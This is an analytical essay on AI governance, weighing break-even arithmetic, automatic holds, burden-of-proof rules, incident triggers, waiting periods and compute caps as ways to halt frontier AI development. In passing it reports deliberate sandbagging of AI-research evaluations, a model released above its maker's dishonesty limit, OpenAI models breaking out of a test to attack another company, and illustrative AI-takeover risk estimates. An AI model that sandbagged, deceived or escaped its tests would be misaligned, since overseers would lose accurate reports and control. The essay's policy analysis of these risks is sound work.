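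Small differences in the estimated speed-up already matter. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this judgement than before because models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the statement with the private version of the same report. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

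In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. They would not have come close to the common version of the threshold, which uses a factor of five.

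## Whether an inexact measure can support an automatic halt

A company can sometimes act on a number as rough as METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed. To decide whether to halt, it only needs to know whether the risk outweighs the downsides of halting, not the risk's exact size.

### The break-even probability

Let *L* be the loss from some harm, *C* the cost of halting, and *p* the probability, given the test score, of harm that the halt would avert. Harm that would happen anyway doesn't count, for example because criminals can use a rival's model instead. Halting is worthwhile when

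p × L > C

so the break-even probability is C ÷ L.

Suppose a cyberattack would do $10 billion of damage and delaying the model would cost $100 million. The break-even probability is then 1%. If experts' estimates of *p* range from 2% to 20%, they differ by up to a factor of ten, but all are above 1%. The experts should therefore all favor halting, and a more precise harm model would not change the decision.

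If the estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, the rule doesn't settle whether the company should halt. Averaging them doesn't settle it either, because the average depends on how much weight each estimate gets. If *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 2%, and the company should halt. If nineteen experts say 0.1% and one says 10%, the average is about 0.6%, and the company should continue. Choosing between those weights requires the kind of evidence that a validated harm model would supply.

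Hospitals, banks and other victims would bear most of the $10 billion loss, while the developer would bear much of the $100 million cost. A developer that expected to pay for a tenth of the damage and counted only its own money would put the break-even at 10%.

Some decisions can be made even when the probability of catastrophe is very uncertain. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI lab that needs more computing power for safety research and can take it from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers is the better option if they stand to gain a lot from the finished technology. Otherwise the lab should draw on capability research as well. In Gan's simulations, the threshold between these two cases is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%, so a regulator could choose the source without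 knowing which figure is right. The regulator would still need the probability to judge whether the result was safe enough, because diverting computing power from customers lowered the risk from 75% to 51% and from 25% to 14%.

A short hold has a lower break-even probability than a long delay. If a two-week hold costs $10 million and gives reviewers time to recognize a dangerous model half the time, the break-even is $10 million ÷ (0.5 × $10 billion), or 0.2%. Reviewers will also mistake some safe models for dangerous ones. If they impose the $100 million delay on a tenth of safe models, the expected cost of each hold doubles to about $20 million, and the break-even rises to about 0.4%. The company can therefore act on estimates too low to justify the full delay, but a range from 0.1% to 10% still includes values above and below the break-even.

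An inexact measure can support an automatic halt only if the halt comes early enough and the company can lift it with little loss. A developer can restart a paused training run, but a halt after the weights are published comes too late because the developer can't recall them.

The calculation doesn't work if nobody can say how bad the harm could be. For a loss of $10 trillion, the break-even probability falls to 0.001%, and no existing test could show that the risk is lower. Reactor regulators could assume the worst pipe break because a pipe can do no worse than break completely. The possible losses from advanced AI include human extinction, and people don't agree on what figure to put on that.

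People also disagree about how much harm a halt would do. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with the stakes of regulating it too little. She also thinks that if people stopped AI development, it would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. The pseudonymous essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues instead that investors' momentum drives much of the progress in AI, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter" that would be hard to end. It also argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk to humanity's existence. If that is right, the harm from a pause is as hard to bound as the loss the pause is meant to prevent, and dividing one by the other gives no useful break-even.

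The argument about investors applies much better to a long industry-wide pause than to a short hold at one company. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November 2026, the day it announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. One day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a long pause, but it suggests that this delay did not alarm them.

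### What goes wrong with fixed rules

A correct rule for halting can still look wrong nearly every time it triggers a halt. If the probability of harm is 1% each time, an average of 99 halts in 100 will prevent nothing, and nobody can tell afterwards which one prevented harm. People who have lost $100 million several times with no visible benefit will want a higher threshold. Reactor engineers limit false alarms by leaving a gap between normal power and the level that triggers a shutdown. AI developers can't keep such a gap for long, because they build each new model to score higher than the last.

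A promise that a company will abandon under pressure may be worse than no promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the policy in which Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company won't follow. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Defenders of automatic rules can answer that false alarms should be made cheap, because a company has less reason to abandon a rule if each false alarm costs it $10 million rather than $100 million.

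Companies can also game a fixed measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, that a company might deliberately make its models underperform on tests of their ability to do AI research. They think auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on such tasks and by using AI systems to search the company's work for signs of it. Subtler methods would be harder to catch. Under a limit on pretraining loss, a company could also rely more on reinforcement learning.

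But companies can influence human judges too. Lifland and colleagues expect AI companies to pressure outside assessors to find their models safe, and think it is hard to build an institution that can resist that pressure.

Tests also go out of date, as Magic's coding trigger did. Koessler and colleagues see an advantage in risk thresholds because they avoid locking in safety measures prematurely. A rule based on a test could include an expiry date and name someone other than the developer to choose the next test. That would keep the developer from picking an easier one, though the new threshold would need its own justification.

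Companies most often object that a company that halts alone only helps its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants the industry to slow down, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

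In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies to the general objection with a more limited plan. One company would stop its largest training runs, move the staff to safety work and products, and start again if the others didn't follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition. In the break-even rule, this plan limits *C*.

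Lifland and colleagues make a similar argument about a whole country. They put America's lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimate that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. On that estimate, the United States could delay for some time without losing its lead, but not indefinitely.

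### What goes wrong with judgement

The people who decide whether to continue usually work for a company that gains from continuing. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) describe thresholds as one of the few mechanisms that might make companies willing to refuse a release. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, with a safety margin for uncertainty.

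Anthropic's February 2026 policy gives the company more room for judgement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had replaced hard barriers with "reasonable-to-us arguments", though he appreciated its honesty about the change (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Chris Painter is concerned about danger that grows gradually. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* explains his concern: a series of rationalizations could lead a company to do something it would once have refused to do.

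The companies' records partly support this worry. Anthropic narrowed its upper biological threshold after noticing that models already met the old wording, and xAI released a coding model that was well over the company's limit on dishonesty. But in 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Critical cyber threshold so that a weaker model would reach it.

xAI's limit was a number, and the company ignored it. Writing a rule in advance therefore isn't enough if the company can override the rule alone. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, treats the ability to evaluate risk and the ability to restrain development as separate requirements. A harm model helps with the first. The second depends on who can make the company stop.

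Irving points out that judgement is also a problem for promises that depend on other companies. A company that promises to pause if its rivals seem willing to would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their intentions, which companies rarely do. A company that simply pauses and watches what happens needs less of that evidence.

Waiting for a better harm model is also dangerous. Lifland and colleagues argue that when a single failure would be irreversible, assessors must estimate risk in advance, because they could only check their estimates once it was too late. They also warn against waiting for an agreed milestone, such as AI that fully automates programming. By the time everyone accepts that AI has reached it, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have changed its mind.

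A halt can also come too early. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because that year's models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently by themselves, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling later ones. Amodei thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, how much harm a halt averts depends on what people do during it, and a harm model built only from test scores would leave that out.

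### Designs that need less from a harm model

Several designs avoid asking one test score to justify a long halt:

| Design | What it measures | Who decides | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic hold, then review | A test score or alarm | The reading starts the hold; reviewers decide whether to extend it | Reviewers clear the model or the hold expires |
| Burden of proof on the developer | Evidence that the risk is below a limit | An outside assessor or regulator | The assessor accepts the evidence |
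| Incident trigger | Something a model has already done | Whoever classifies the incident | The company finds and fixes the cause, ideally with outside approval |
| Waiting period | Time since training ended | Nobody, once the rule applies; auditors check compliance | Automatically, at the end of the period |

Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. The proposal draws on several of these designs.

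#### Holding first and reviewing afterwards

An automatic hold needs only enough evidence to justify a short interruption. A 3+3 cancer trial can tolerate many false stops because each does little harm, and the same would be true of a two-week hold. OpenAI's rule for suspicious training runs works on the same principle and gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false.

Koessler and her co-authors list other responses that stop short of a simple ban. A company that exceeds a limit might have to notify its board, run deeper tests with outsiders, or tell a regulator that can veto the next step.

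TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic took to American lawmakers, which includes an independent review but leaves the decision to halt a release to a court. Registered evaluators would test a company's models and report within 72 hours if they found that one could cause at least $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The Commerce Department would then present the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to stop the release.

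The judge would have no financial stake in the answer, unlike the panels at AI companies. But a limit on what a model *could* do leaves out how likely that is to happen, so judges would have to supply much of the missing harm model case by case.

Any such design has to specify what happens if the reviewers can't reach a conclusion, and with estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10%, they often won't. If the hold then lapses, the developer can wait it out. If the hold continues, the developer has to prove that the model is safe.

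#### Making the developer show safety

Putting the burden of proof on the developer settles the cases that the break-even rule leaves undecided. If the break-even probability were 1%, the developer would have to show that the probability of harm is below 1%, and an estimated range that reached 10% would keep the model on hold.

The AI Futures Project proposed a version of this in August 2026. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would average their estimates and enforce a limit on the risk. For illustration, Lifland and colleagues suppose that development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could lower this to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. They convert the 40% into a risk limit of roughly 1% per company per month.

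A monthly limit of about 1% per company keeps the total risk near 40% if three companies share it for 18 months, since 1 − 0.6^(1/54) is about 0.9%. If the slowdown stretched the same period to three years, the monthly limit would have to fall to about 0.5%. The authors concede that even 1% is enormously high by aviation standards, but they chose it because they doubted that the United States could do much better alone.

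This design requires a harm model to end a halt rather than to start one. A company can be stopped without proof that its AI model is dangerous, but it can't restart until somebody persuades the assessors that the model is safe enough. If no one can estimate the risk reliably, the halt may never end, or the assessors may give in and allow a restart.

Amodei's outline includes a milder form. He wants to slow development by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay). The decisions would follow a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary or secretive judgements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks contested judgement calls are hard to avoid given the state of risk assessment. He still supports giving the government this power, because he trusts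 the companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. To pace development, however, he would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research.

#### Triggers on incidents

An incident can replace part of a harm model with an observation. People could argue about whether a model would break out of a test and attack another company until OpenAI's models did so in July 2026. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: that breach and the speed at which AI was improving AI. He urged every leading company to act as if the breach had been its own.

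The incident still isn't enough to predict how bad the next one will be. The breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar goals could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast needs a harm model as much as any test score does.

Incident triggers are most useful where small harms come before large ones, as in computer security. They would offer little protection against a first successful biological attack, which might itself be catastrophic.

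Automatic halts based on incidents also depend on companies reporting what happened. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the duty depends on one definition and that its scope is legally uncertain. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, in May 2026. A rule that also halted a company's work after each report would give the company another reason to read the definition narrowly. Amodei's outline would require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, which helps only if an outsider can check for omissions.

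The company that had the incident shouldn't decide alone when to resume, as OpenAI did after its breach.

#### Waiting periods

Amodei's speed limit is mostly a waiting period. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could make the wait substantially longer. Amodei proposes this to distinguish ordinary uses of AI in research, which companies have relied on for years, from AI that builds its own successors without human involvement.

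Applying the rule doesn't require estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and the wait is long enough to be useful. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit within 90 days but not 60. The rule still contains a capability threshold, because somebody must decide which models are "significantly" better. A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

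Lifland and colleagues had suggested a version without that weakness. Companies could use an AI model in research only if the model had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Auditors would need to know only the model's age and whether a task counted as AI research, although exceptions for testing and safety work would make the second harder to determine.

Anthropic has started with a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

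Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how far each measure would push back two milestones:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same method, the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

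Amodei said that no particular incident or concern triggered the six-week delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic therefore decides both when to stop and when to start again. Its pause in the general release of new frontier models has a clearer condition. The pause lasts until the filters against misuse improve, but Anthropic also judges when they have improved enough.

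A waiting period ends regardless of what the evaluators find, unless another rule allows an extension. It also restricts only the company's internal use of the model. Lifland and colleagues see an advantage in letting the public use a model before the company uses it for AI research, because society gets more time to respond. But if a model helps people attack computers or make weapons, early public access could enable those harms, so a waiting period can't replace limits on release.

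### Pausing without waiting for a trigger

Lifland would not wait for any of these signals. In his December response to Amodei, he argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. He disagrees with Amodei's suggestion that good choices at home could make the risks very small, and thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development.

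The group's August paper reported less agreement. All its authors favoured an immediate moderate trial, and aggressive limits once AI could fully automate programming. Some thought aggressive limits were already clearly worthwhile, while others thought they would be neutral or only slightly beneficial for now.

The group has several ways to impose a slowdown without testing a model's abilities. One is to require companies to devote, for example, 70% of their computing power to customers and another 25% to safety research whose results they publish. A temporary pause would raise the customers' share to 100%. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose a cap on the share used to make models more capable. Companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. They roughly estimate that a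 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by a year.

Computing power is easier to measure than danger. Larsen and Dean admit that research is hard to divide cleanly into work that improves capabilities and work that doesn't, but they argue in a supplement that auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to evade the cap. That would be far more precise than any estimate of catastrophic risk. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that fixed shares gain most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, when it is least useful.

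The proposal still needs a harm model to some extent. It has no threshold because its supporters think the risk is already far above the break-even point, or soon will be. Anyone who puts the chance of takeover as high as the 75% in the group's illustration, if development continues at full speed, doesn't need a finer measurement. Those who think the chance is a thousandth of that would want a reason to start now, which the audits can't provide.

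### Reducing the harm instead of stopping the model

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by what models can do. They favour a broad set of defences, of which making models behave as intended is only one part. They want resilience, which they call the most neglected part today, to become central.

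The four theses concern institutions and defences, and none sets a level of ability at which a developer should stop. But resilience affects where that level should be. If better backups and faster repairs cut the damage from the $10 billion attack to $2 billion, the break-even probability for a $100 million delay rises from 1% to 5%. A company could then safely continue with some models that it should have held back before these improvements.

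Resilience also helps whichever estimate of the risk is right, and it helps against models whose developers never agreed to a threshold. But it can't help much with losses that leave nobody to recover. And if organizations change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, many hospitals and small businesses will be slow to improve their defences too. Attackers don't have to wait for them, so a short hold may still be worthwhile if it gives defenders time to repair the flaws that a new model can find.
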